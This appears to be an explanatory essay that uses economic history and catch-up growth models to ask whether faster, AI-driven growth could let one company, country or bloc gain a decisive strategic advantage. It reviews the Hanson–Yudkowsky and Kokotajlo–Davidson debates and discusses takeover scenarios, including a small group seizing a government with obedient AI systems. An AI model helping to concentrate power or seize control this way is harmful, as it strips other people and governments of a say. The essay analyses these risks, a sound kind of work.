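Industrialising first never gave Britain a large share of world output. Its share was 9.0% in 1870, when the United States already had 8.8%, and by 1913 the American share was more than twice Britain's. The neighbours that could copy British methods were never far behind. British income per head in 1870 was only about 1.7 times France's, or three-quarters of a doubling, because it took 55 years to double.

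Countries that did not copy those methods fell much further behind. Historians call the widening gap between Europe and much of the rest of the world the Great Divergence. In 1820 China had the world's largest economy, with 33% of world output. By 1950 its share was 4.5%. Over the same period, its income per head fell from $600 to $439 (in 1990 prices) while Britain's quadrupled. For more than a century China did not follow the British path, so its delay grew by a year every year instead of staying at a few decades. In India, which was under British rule for much of this time, income per head was the same in 1870 as in 1820. A follower may stay behind because the leader holds it back, which the formula does not include.

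Mali is a more extreme case. British income per head was roughly five times Mali's in 1800 and is roughly 25 times Mali's today, after adjusting for differences in prices. The earlier ratio uses estimates for West Africa as a whole, and Our World in Data warns that sub-Saharan Africa has no official statistics from before 1950. In Maddison's figures, average African income in 2001 was at a level that Britain had passed in the 1760s. Despite this uncertainty, the gap was clearly wider two centuries after growth sped up than at the start, which supports Andersen's objection.

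China's later history supports the more hopeful view. From 1973 to 2001, its income per head grew by 5.3% a year, more than twice as fast as Britain's had in any of Maddison's periods, and the gap between the two countries narrowed from 14-fold to less than sixfold. The Council of Economic Advisers calls the last 25 years a great convergence because many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones. But this catching up came after more than a century in which Britain and then the United States had the advantage.

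Scholars disagree about how much of the Great Divergence came from the acceleration. Maddison estimates that Western Europe drew level with China in the fourteenth century and was twice as rich by 1820. If so, nearly two-fifths of the 1913 gap, measured in doublings, existed before growth sped up much. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argues that Chinese and European incomes were still comparable in the late eighteenth century. If he is right, almost the whole gap opened during the acceleration, and the Industrial Revolution is stronger evidence for the effect the formula describes.

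These historical gaps are much smaller than those very fast growth could produce. The 25-fold gap between Britain and Mali is 4.6 doublings, and it took two centuries to grow from a fivefold gap. If output doubled monthly, a follower six months behind would fall six doublings behind, a 64-fold gap, in half a year. At Binder's growth rates for present production methods, the same delay would leave the follower about as far behind as France was behind Britain, or less.

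### Whether first movers gained less each time

In the blog post *History of Transition Inequality*, Hanson treats the arrival of humans, farming and industry as earlier jumps in growth, and takes comfort from them because the first group's advantage over everyone else shrank each time. At some points in human prehistory, at most a few thousand people became the ancestors of everyone now alive. When farming spread through Europe, Africa and Bali, incoming farmers contributed only about 20% to 50% of the later population, because local people learned their methods quickly enough to survive. Western Europeans, who industrialized first, were about 18% of humanity in 1500, and Hanson doubts that more than half of people today descend from them, which puts their relative gain in descendants below 2.5-fold.

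The 18% population share is probably too high. Maddison estimates that in 1500 Western Europe had 13.1% of world population and 17.8% of world output. With the lower population share, the gain could have been almost fourfold, still much less than the first humans achieved.

A bigger problem is that counting descendants misses most of what the pioneers of industry gained. Hanson concedes that they gained more in GDP than in descendants. The share of world output produced by Western Europe and the countries its settlers dominated, such as the United States, rose from about 18% in 1500 to 57% in 1950. Western European income per head rose from 1.3 times China's to ten times. A commenter on the post argued that the inequality that matters is in power, and a small minority of the world's people ruled colonies on several continents in this period. So the decline that Hanson finds in one measure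 is weak evidence about whether the first movers in the next transition could dominate the others.

A second post, *Outside View of Singularity*, offers three reasons for the decline. First, growth eras now span fewer human generations, so first movers have less time to outbreed everyone else. Second, people now share information better, so others can copy a new method instead of losing out to those who have it. Third, competitors who depend on one another displace each other less. For example, Britain gained little over the rest of Western Europe, with which it was closely connected, while Western Europe gained much more over outsiders. Hanson concludes that the next transition should produce only moderate inequality, and nothing like an AI in a basement taking over the world.

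The first reason may not hold for AI. Hanson acknowledges that it depends on the length of a generation, and he points out in IEEE Spectrum that making machine workers takes far less time than raising and educating people. If a generation of AI workers lasts hours, many generations would fit within even a one-month doubling time.

Hanson also assumes that a head start lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time. If so, faster growth does not widen the gap, because the delay D shrinks in inverse proportion to the growth rate g. A head start of a tenth of a doubling time puts the leader 7% ahead whether the economy doubles in 25 years or in a month. The argument for a decisive lead then depends entirely on whether delays shrink that much in practice.

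The other two reasons depend on how openly AI spreads. One commenter on the second post observed that farming and industrial methods are easy to work out from the products, while a company can keep an AI system's code on its own servers. Interdependence is harder to judge because it is unclear which historical group an AI project most resembles. No British mill owner came close to ruling Britain, so if AI projects are like mill owners, some will become very rich but remain subject to the state. If they are more like countries, one may lead the others for a few decades, as Britain did. History supports the case for domination only at the scale of a continent, and that domination took many competing states to achieve.

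The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the comparison in a 2008 debate with Hanson. He thought the only event similar in size to AI improving itself was the appearance of the first molecule that could copy itself. Nothing else existed that could trade with that molecule or imitate it, and all life today descends from it. Hanson replied that economists' ideas about growth and innovation had explained many different events, while Yudkowsky's ideas were largely untested. Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. Three or four past transitions are too few to show which analogy is better.

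## Whether delays shorten when everything speeds up

Faster growth widens the gap between two rivals only if the follower's delay shrinks by a smaller factor than growth speeds up. If the economy grew 26 times as fast as it does today, it would grow as much in a week as it now does in six months. A company that now needs six months to copy a rival's product would fall no further behind in size than it does today if it could copy the product in a week.

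Let D₀ be the delay at today's growth rate, g₀, and suppose that at a faster rate g the delay becomes

D = D₀ × (g₀ / g)^θ

The exponent θ (theta) measures how strongly delays respond to speed. If θ is 0, they stay the same however fast the economy grows. If θ is 1, they shrink in exact proportion, so growth ten times as fast cuts a delay to a tenth. Putting this delay into the earlier formula for the size lead, e^(gD), gives

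size lead = e^(g₀ × D₀ × s^(1 − θ))

where s is the speedup, g / g₀. The gap grows with speed if θ is below 1. At θ = 1 speed drops out of the formula, and above 1 faster growth narrows the gap.

The table starts from a follower that is one year, and therefore 3%, behind in an economy growing at 3% a year.

| θ | Delay when growth is 30 times as fast | Size lead | Delay when output doubles monthly | Size lead |
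|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 2.5 | 1 year | 4,100 |
| 0.25 | 5 months | 1.47 | 3 months | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 67 days | 1.18 | 22 days | 1.65 |
| 0.75 | 28 days | 1.07 | 5 days | 1.13 |
| 1 | 12 days | 1.03 | 32 hours | 1.03 |
| 1.25 | 5 days | 1.01 | 8 hours | 1.01 |

If growth becomes 30 times as fast, the leader ends up 2.5 times as large as the follower if the delay stays at a year (θ = 0), but only 18% larger if θ is 0.5. If θ is 1, its lead stays at the original 3%. The 64-fold lead calculated for a six-month delay assumed that θ is 0. Hanson's assumption that a head start lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time is equivalent to θ = 1.

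The value of θ can matter more than the growth rate. At θ = 0.5, moving from a 30-fold speedup in growth to monthly doubling raises the lead from 18% to 65%. Lowering θ from 0.5 to 0 with monthly doubling makes the leader 4,100 times as large as its rival, instead of 65% larger. With monthly doubling, the leader would be more than twice as large only if a one-year delay shrank less than 12-fold while growth sped up 277-fold.

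### A lead of months that is worth decades

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) argued that leads could stay about as long as they are now while becoming far more valuable. He accepted Christiano's expectation that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast, with many projects contributing to progress. Even so, he gave at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

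Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thinks the Germany of 1939 would probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. On this argument, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them. If progress runs 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years of progress takes only 0.3 to 3 years, and technology projects often lead their competitors by that long.

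Readers doubted that 30 years would always be enough. One pointed to the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The defenders' heavy weapons came largely from a war that had ended in 1989, yet the invasion still ended in political defeat for the United States. Another noted that the figure comes from great powers, which already make up a large part of the world. A project that spends a hundred-thousandth of world output would need almost 17 doublings just to match everyone else.

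The argument also holds that a project could keep its lead. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to become only slightly more frequent, because people would still work in companies and governments much like today's. Even successful spying doesn't erase a lead at once. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Britain failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo argued that a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project.

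In the essay's main scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead and stops publishing, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months. At 10 to 100 times the old pace, six months would bring as much progress as 5 to 50 years did before. Kokotajlo gave the figure as 15 to 150 years, which would require 30 to 300 times the old pace.

A project also has to be able to afford secrecy. Kokotajlo saw no reason why a faster economy would make investors much less patient. He pointed out that AI companies can go years without a profit, and that DeepMind was then losing something like a billion dollars a year of its parent company's money. But if the economy doubled every year, investors whose wealth stood still for three years would see their share of the world's wealth fall to an eighth, so faster growth would press projects to earn money sooner. A project could do so without revealing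 its technology by selling answers from a system that stays on its own servers, much as Google sells access to its search engine without publishing the algorithm.

### Why a stock of secrets buys less time

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument, one that none of the essay's critics had noticed. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explains that the essay had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage.)

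The correction uses a simple model in which projects progress by discovering ideas. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones. A project can keep each discovery secret or let everyone use it, and rivals may rediscover the ideas it keeps secret.

Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and the follower has 10. If the follower gains 30 ideas a year, it needs three years to make up the difference of 90. If research everywhere speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 300 ideas a year and makes up the difference in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would then need a lead of 900 ideas.

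How much the time lead shrinks depends on how much research is public. If every project keeps all its research secret (θ = 0), each follows the same path on its own. The leader's advantage in ideas grows, but the time lead stays fixed, as it did for the two cars leaving the village.

If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of its acceleration comes from outside the project. Kokotajlo compares this to a strong wind that pushes two cars equally. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the second car covers it in much less time. The time lead shrinks almost in proportion to the speedup, so θ is close to 1. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

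One reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the ideas the leader has rather than on how far ahead in time they put the leader. Kokotajlo thought a better model might work that way. The 90 secrets would then be as useful after the speedup as before it, but the leader would have less time to use them.

This correction applies most strongly to secrets that the leader collected before progress sped up, because during the fast period the leader also discovers new secrets faster. Suppose it does a tenth of all useful research and hides its results, while everyone else shares theirs. After a year, the leader has all of the year's new ideas and the others have nine-tenths of them. At their own pace, the others need another 41 days to find as many as the leader had by then. This delay is the same whether the year brought a hundred ideas or ten thousand, but at 100 times today's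 pace, 41 days brings as much progress as 11 years does now.

The time lead gained this way depends heavily on the leader's share of research. A project that does 1% of the research gains less than four days a year, while one that does 30% gains about five months. This fits Kokotajlo's revised view that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage. The calculation favors the leader because it treats all ideas as equally important and assumes that other projects gain nothing from knowing what is possible.

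Kokotajlo withdrew the claim that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping a lead of 0.3 to 3 years for several years, but still believed that such a lead would be enough for a decisive advantage and that leads of this size are common. A leader might still extend its lead by attracting talent and investment, collecting data from more users, or lobbying for rules that keep competitors out, but these effects would have to be very strong to offset the automatic shrinkage of its lead. In the discussion below the review, Kokotajlo still tentatively predicted that a decisive advantage is more likely with AI than in earlier accelerations, because leaks and spying won't speed up as much as the technology.

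### Who does the copying

Kokotajlo expanded on that last point in 2025, in reply to Davidson, who had suggested that technology might spread too quickly for one country to outgrow the rest. Kokotajlo argued that if China were advancing at 100 times the normal pace, American engineers would still need about as long as they do now to take apart a new Chinese product, work out how to make it and start production, and by then the product would be obsolete. Leaks might even become rarer, because once AI systems did all the sensitive work, no employee would know the secrets and no human spy could get a job doing that work.

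Davidson answered that an economy growing 100 times as fast would also ship goods and adopt new products much faster. Copying should speed up at least as much as inventing, because a copier starts with more clues. An AI system that can design a robot from scratch can presumably also design one after examining a finished robot. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but suspected that they had always mattered less for spreading technology than selling and publishing.

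Kokotajlo had been thinking of followers without comparable AI, while Davidson had been thinking of countries whose AI was about as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo accepted that copying could run almost 100 times as fast in Davidson's case. The remaining case was a follower whose AI is several months behind. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write, a project six months behind still lacks AI as good as the best human researchers when the leader's research on AI software is running at 100 times its old pace. Such a follower would copy faster than people can, but much more slowly than the leader invents. Davidson thought it plausible that this would be too slow, but expected the follower's AI to roughly catch up once the leader's software improved more slowly.

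So θ is near 0 for people working without AI and near 1 for a rival with equally good AI. The argument is therefore partly circular, because a follower can copy quickly only if its AI is not already far behind. A small initial delay may shrink as growth speeds up, while a large one persists.

Delays also have several parts, which a single exponent doesn't capture. Suppose a tenth of a one-year delay is steps that nobody can hurry, such as waiting for a court or a regulator, and the rest shrinks in proportion to growth. When growth is 30 times as fast, the delay falls to 47 days and the leader is 12% ahead. With monthly doubling, the delay falls only to 38 days, almost all of it in the steps that can't be hurried, and the leader is 2.4 times as large as the follower. Once growth is very fast, speeding it up further widens the gap even if only a small part of the copying process depends on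 human work.

Steps that run at human speed, such as permits and paperwork, would slow the leader too. Binder's fastest schedules for building factories leave no time for them, so an economy can grow that fast only after it has removed people from most decisions. The argument that these steps hold back the follower is therefore strongest when the leader has removed people from most decisions and the follower has not.

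### Two models of catching up

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, compared the technology that firms use with the best technology known at the time. In their simpler model, firms adopt each technology a certain number of years after it is invented. This delay is shorter when managers are better educated, but it does not depend on the pace of invention, so θ is 0.

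Nelson and Phelps found this unrealistic, because the delay should depend on how much firms would gain from the techniques they have not yet adopted. When invention speeds up, more of these techniques accumulate and adopting them becomes more profitable. In their second model, the follower therefore improves faster the further behind it is:

rate of improvement = φ × (leader's level − follower's level)

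Here φ (phi) is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes per year, and it rises with education. If the leader grows steadily at rate g, the follower eventually grows at the same rate, and its level is φ / (φ + g) times the leader's. With φ = 0.1, the follower settles at 77% of the leader's level when the leader grows at 3% a year, and at 10% when the leader grows at 90% a year.

In this model, faster growth shortens the delay, but not by enough to stop the gap from widening. When growth rises from 3% to 90%, the delay falls from 8.7 years to 2.6, yet the follower drops from 77% of the leader's level to 10%. The delay shrinks by a factor of 3.4 while growth rises by a factor of 30, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.36. If the leader's growth jumped from 3% to 90% overnight, most of the follower's decline would come in the first year, when it would fall from 77% to 35% of the leader's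 level. It would fall to 19% within two years.

These results assume that φ stays at 0.1. The follower's relative position depends only on the ratio of g to φ, so it would stay at 77% if φ rose 30-fold along with g. A follower takes about seven years to close half the distance to a leader that has stopped advancing when φ is 0.1, but would take 12 weeks if φ were 3. In the original model, education raises φ because it helps people understand and judge new methods. For example, American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt new techniques earlier. AI that could read technical documents and redesign factories might raise φ much further, but only for followers that had it.

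Nelson and Phelps's second model never leaves a follower behind completely, because the pull of the leader grows with the distance. Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, consider an alternative in which that pull weakens when the follower is very far behind, perhaps because the newest technology no longer suits its skills and equipment. The follower's growth rate is then

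gᵢ + c × (1 − follower's level / leader's level)

where gᵢ is the growth that comes from its own research and c is the strength of catching up. The expression in brackets can never exceed 1, so the follower can never grow faster than gᵢ + c. If the leader grows faster than that, the follower's relative level falls towards zero. Economists call this the logistic model, after the S-shaped curve that the follower traces when it does catch up.

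The table compares the two models for a follower that relies entirely on copying, with φ and c both equal to 0.1.

| Leader's growth rate | Follower's level, pull grows with distance | Delay | Follower's level, logistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 77% | 8.7 years | 70% |
| 9% | 53% | 7.1 years | 10% |
| 30% | 25% | 4.6 years | falls towards 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.6 years | falls towards 0 |
| Monthly doubling | 1.2% | 6 months | falls towards 0 |

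The models give similar results at ordinary growth rates but very different ones at high rates. In the logistic model, if the leader grew at 90% a year, the size of a follower far behind it would halve relative to the leader's about every ten months. But if the follower's own research alone produced growth of 85% a year, the follower would settle at half the leader's level. As in the exchange between Kokotajlo and Davidson, the outcome depends on whether the follower has AI that speeds up its own work.

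Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in an earlier draft of *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, tested the models on the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 and found more support for the logistic version. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to catch up with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years because Americans had become better educated, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

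These results support the idea that a follower can be too far behind to benefit from a leader's technology, but they are weaker evidence about AI. The researchers estimated the threshold from the same data they used to check it, and they did not regard the check as a formal test. The leader's growth also changed little over the period, so the data can't show whether followers catch up faster when the leader accelerates.

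### What happened to delays as growth sped up

Among companies, delays have shortened greatly. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long 46 major new products were on sale in the United States before competitors began to enter the market. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. They attribute most of this drop to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, and some of it to larger markets.

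That is nearly a tenfold fall, and economic growth did not rise by anything like as much. Delays can therefore shrink for reasons that have little to do with growth, and AI might add more such reasons. But a company that enters a market may not have matched the product it competes with, so the figures may exaggerate how quickly followers catch up.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that advanced weapons have become harder to imitate because they are so complex, despite global trade, better communications and cyber-espionage. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to match American stealth fighters. A drawing or a stolen file does not include the experience needed to make thousands of parts work together. If AI made products still more complicated, copying could slow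 down relative to invention, at least for followers without good AI of their own.

The longest record of these delays is in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri 2017), which traces the spread of 25 technologies through 139 countries over two centuries. The paper separates two ways a country can trail the leaders. A technology can arrive late, which shifts the curve of its use over time to the right, or people can use less of it after it arrives, which shifts the curve down.

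New technologies now reach countries much sooner after they are invented. The average delay between invention and adoption was 130 years for mechanical spindles, 49 for the telephone, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. The delay also fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones. Based on trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 took about 79 years to reach non-Western countries and 37 to reach Western ones, while one invented in 1983 took about 14 and 11 years.

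The difference between the two groups' delays fell 12-fold, from about 42 years to 3.4. In Comin and Mestieri's calibration, growth at the frontier rose tenfold over the Industrial Revolution, from 0.2% to 2% a year. These figures imply that θ is roughly 1.1. Late arrival alone would have left non-Western countries about 9% behind at the start and 7% at the end.

But the delays took two centuries to fall, while in the model, frontier growth speeds up in a single jump in 1765. In between, growth was fast but the delays were still those of the slow era. A 42-year delay makes the leader 9% richer than a follower at the old growth rate, but 2.3 times as rich at the new one. Comin and Mestieri find that the late arrival of technologies explains a significant part of the widening income gap in the nineteenth century, but mattered much less in the twentieth. θ was close to 0 at first and rose to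 about 1 as transport, communications and institutions changed. An AI transition lasting a few years would give followers far less time for these changes, although AI might also speed them up.

Income gaps kept widening even after the delays had shrunk, because poor countries made less use of the newer technologies. In 1820, less intensive use made technologies about 55% as productive in non-Western countries as in Western ones. That relative intensity fell by about 0.5% with each later year of invention. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times the level elsewhere in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. The shrinking delays and the widening gap in use together account for about three-quarters of that increase.

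The formula with θ leaves out this second kind of gap because it assumes that a follower eventually does everything the leader did. An AI project could get its rival's software within days and still fall behind if it had far fewer chips to run the software on. Faster copying would then make the two projects' technology more alike without making their output equal.

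## How accelerating growth could let one country or company outgrow the rest

In the earlier examples, the leader pulled ahead because its growth sped up first. But if an economy's growth rate rises with its size, the larger of two economies pulls ahead even when both get the same technology at the same time.

Economies that grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative size, however fast they grow. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one. Whether both grow at 3% or 300% a year, the ratio will still be eight after a century.

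### Growth that rises with size

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone. The argument begins with countries that neither trade nor share technology. Each has its own feedback loop of machines producing more machine workers, which Davidson represents with an equation for hyperbolic growth:

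Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is the time since then, and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose one bloc of countries produces 60 units and the other 40. If k is 0.0005, the larger bloc starts out growing at 3% a year and the smaller at 2%.

| Year | kt | Larger bloc's output | Its growth rate | Smaller bloc's output | Its growth rate | Ratio |
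|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 150 | 7.5% | 67 | 3.3% | 2.25 |
| 30 | 0.015 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 6 |
| 32 | 0.016 | 1,500 | 75% | 111 | 5.6% | 13.5 |
| 33 | 0.0165 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 5.9% | 51 |

In year 30, for example, the larger bloc produces 60 / (1 − 0.9) = 600 units and the smaller one 40 / (1 − 0.6) = 100. The ratio of their outputs rises from 1.5 to 6 over the first 30 years, then more than doubles in the next two. The equation gives the larger bloc infinite output after 33 years and four months, so, like other hyperbolic models, it applies only before then.

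The smaller bloc needs 16 years and eight months to reach 60 units, and it stays that far behind from then on. A difference in size is therefore equivalent to a long delay. Davidson uses this to estimate how fast growth would have to become. At 3% growth, a country that is 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, making the leader 128 times as large as its rival. A project with a six-month head start would need output to double every 26 days to reach the same ratio.

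How much growth the larger side needs depends heavily on its starting share. The next table, calculated from the same equation, shows the size of the world economy, as a multiple of its starting size, when the larger side reaches 90% and 99% of it.

| Starting split | World output when the leader has 90% | World output when the leader has 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5 to 49.5 | 222 times | 2,475 times |
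| 55 to 45 | 22 times | 245 times |
| 60 to 40 | 11 times | 119 times |
| 73 to 27 | 4 times | 43 times |

A side with a bare majority might run into physical limits before it got far ahead. At today's energy efficiency, an economy 2,475 times as large would need up to half the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface.

The equation also makes growth respond very strongly to size, because an economy's growth rate doubles each time its output doubles. If output had to quadruple to double the growth rate, a leader that started with 60% of world output would not reach 99% until world output had grown about 960-fold, instead of 119-fold.

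There is little historical evidence that the equation applies to single countries. The long acceleration that Davidson reviewed in 2021 was in world output. It does not show that each country's growth depends on its own size, and because countries trade with and copy one another, there is reason to expect that their growth doesn't.

### Why the leader needs more than half

When countries trade, each can use what the others produce, so growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the others would form a bloc three times its size. By the time that bloc had grown tenfold, the American share of world output would have fallen to less than 5%.

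Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. With that much, it can refuse to trade and still pull ahead, so it can demand favourable terms if it does trade. A country or bloc with less than half would lose share by refusing, so threatening to refuse gives it little bargaining power. Davidson notes that the United States has not gained a majority of world output through trade in the past hundred years.

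The country that leads in AI might come to produce more than half of world output during the transition. Britain's share rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The United States now produces one unit of output for every three produced elsewhere. If that ratio also rose eightfold, to eight units for every three, the American share would be about 73%. By the same calculation, China's share would rise from about 20% to two-thirds.

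But most of Britain's rise came before growth sped up much. In Maddison's figures, Britain's share of world output rose only about 1.7-fold between 1820 and 1870. The same increase would take the United States only to about 37%. Britain is therefore weak evidence that one country could reach a majority of world output, although AI could spread more slowly between countries than steam engines did.

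A group of allies would start much closer to the threshold. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output. They could pass the threshold without any lead in AI, but with such a narrow majority the gap would widen very slowly. It would widen much faster if they could keep other countries from accelerating, for example by denying them advanced chips.

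A more general argument is that anyone who grows by trading also makes their partners grow. Suppose a company with one unit of wealth trades with a world that has 100, and each side gains one unit. The company doubles, while the rest of the world grows by 1%. If the company and the rest of the world later have 50 units each, the same deal makes each side 2% larger. So a trader can outgrow everyone else most easily when it is small. Tesla's revenue grew by about 50% a year for a decade, a 58-fold rise, but this was possible only because it began with a tiny share of the car market.

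*The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) reaches a similar conclusion in a formal model. Each country makes its own kinds of goods and also uses other countries' goods. Without trade, a country that saved more could grow faster than the others forever. With trade, it has to lower the price of its goods to sell its growing output. New machines then earn less, so the country invests less, while its demand for imports raises the return on investment elsewhere. Even a small amount of trade eventually brings every country to the same growth rate, though countries with better technology stay richer.

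Acemoglu and Ventura estimate that when a country catches up one percentage point a year faster, its export prices fall by about 0.6 points relative to its import prices. Their theory also fits the period from 1960 to 1990, when income differences between countries changed little. But they note that these differences had widened considerably over the previous hundred years, so trade does not always keep countries' incomes from diverging.

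The model may not apply to a country with very advanced AI. In the model, every country is small compared with the world, and doubling a country's machines at most doubles what it can make. The result also depends on countries specialising, and a country whose robots could make everything it needed would not have to sell more and more exports at falling prices.

The argument about shared gains depends on how trading partners divide them. A company that was the only seller of advanced AI could charge each buyer nearly as much as the AI was worth to that buyer, so the buyers would grow very little from the trade.

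### Goods that no country makes alone

No country can yet make everything that fast growth requires. Making advanced chips, for instance, requires lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson points out that the United States would have to rediscover ASML's methods before it could produce more chips alone.

Robot production also depends on several countries. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than every other country combined, according to *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. But Japanese and European firms still dominate the traditional robot industry, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026). China's makers of humanoid robots rely on chips and software from the American company Nvidia, though *Embodied AI*, by the German China-research institute MERICS, finds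 that they are rapidly moving to domestic suppliers for other hardware.

Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half. Regaining the lost output takes about 1.6 doublings, which is 40 years at today's pace but 19 months if output doubles every year and seven weeks if it doubles every month. If the growth rate were also proportional to the economy's size, recovery would take nearly twice as long. A government might accept that loss in return for lasting dominance. It could also separate its economy gradually, so that output only grew more slowly for a while and never fell. Or it could threaten to end trade to get a deal that let it pull ahead without doing so.

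The example works because both sides lose the same proportion. If the leader fell from 60 units to 20 while the others fell only from 40 to 20, the leader would lose its advantage. To keep its advantage, the leader has to be able to replace its imports about as easily as the rest of the world can replace the leader's AI.

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how much bargaining power a supplier like ASML would have. Davidson thought ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and work with the next AI project instead. Kokotajlo answered that the leading project could buy ASML, steal its data, hire its staff or pay its suppliers to build the same machines. Davidson doubted that theft would work, since companies like ASML already guard against it. He also expected a replacement to take many months even with excellent AI, which could use up most of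 a six-month lead. He thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that ASML would gain nothing by waiting if the leader could stop the next project from ever catching up.

### Factories and workers abroad

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. The leading country could try to protect its technology, but others may need very little information to copy it. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, a single graph of how performance rose with thinking time made similar systems much easier to build.

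Even if nobody copied anything, the leader's AI would be most valuable when combined with resources that other countries own. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI to direct workers in, say, Germany, who would use existing German machines to build better robots. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany, so much of the new industry would grow abroad even though the United States led in AI.

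Who profits would depend on competition. If several American companies sold similar AI, they would undercut each other on price, and German manufacturers could keep most of the gains. If only one American company sold it, that company could keep most of the gains and might eventually buy the German factories. It could also instruct its AI not to help customers copy American technology.

Kokotajlo agreed that the leader would build abroad but doubted that this would help the countries where it built. He compared it to European colonists, who built mines, railways and plantations on other people's land, often with local labour, and took most of the gains. Davidson found the comparison chilling but pointed out that output from Germany counts as German, and the German government can tax it. This protects Germany only as long as it can enforce its laws on the company.

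A leading country would have to restrict its own companies to keep its technology at home. An American company deciding whether to sell a robot abroad considers its own profit, not how much foreign competitors will learn from the robot. Each sale makes the United States richer but reduces its share of future world output. Banning such sales would cost American companies a lot of revenue and could lead their customers to buy from Chinese competitors instead. It would also make other democracies poorer for the sake of American dominance, which many Americans would oppose.

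Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized control of the government might also make the effort, using obedient AI systems to enforce it. A group that ran the country through one AI system would be much closer to a single project with decisive power than an alliance, which would contain many governments and companies.

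### Whether the winners would split again

Members of a winning bloc might worry that they could be cut off next. Davidson illustrates this with 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Six rounds after the original split, only two people would be left in the bloc. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer a rule that no majority ever cuts off a minority.

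Davidson gives several reasons why a group might break away even if it fears that a smaller group of its members will later do the same. People stage coups even though doing so sets a dangerous precedent. An alliance of democracies might be confident that no smaller group of its members would have an equally strong reason to break away, and AI might help members make binding promises to one another. If the group is a single country, its government can prevent half of its economy from cutting off the other half.

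That last reason assumes the government stays strong enough to do so. One reader of Davidson's argument objected that governments get much of their power from the population. If a few people owned the machines that did all the work, those owners might no longer need the rest of the country, and the government might be unable to make them stay.

### Claiming resources in space

A lead can outlast the growth that produced it if the leader has claimed resources that its followers need. The largest unclaimed resource is the energy of the sun, of which less than a billionth reaches the Earth. The sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface would allow about 12 doublings of energy use, and using the rest of the sun's output would allow about 30 more.

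Suppose a country's technological lead gives it 90% of world output for a few years. If the country stays on Earth, growth eventually stops, the others reach the same level of technology and its share falls. If every country claims resources in space in proportion to its output during those years, the leader gets 90% of them. The others can later match its technology, but together they will still have only a tenth of the energy those resources provide. In this example, which follows Davidson, moving into space makes a temporary lead permanent. *How to make the future better* reaches the same conclusion for a single company as well as for a country.

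The lead grows only if the leader can claim a larger share of new resources than its current share of the economy. A country with 60% of world output would have to capture more than 60% of the sun's energy, for example, and other countries would have strong reasons to prevent that.

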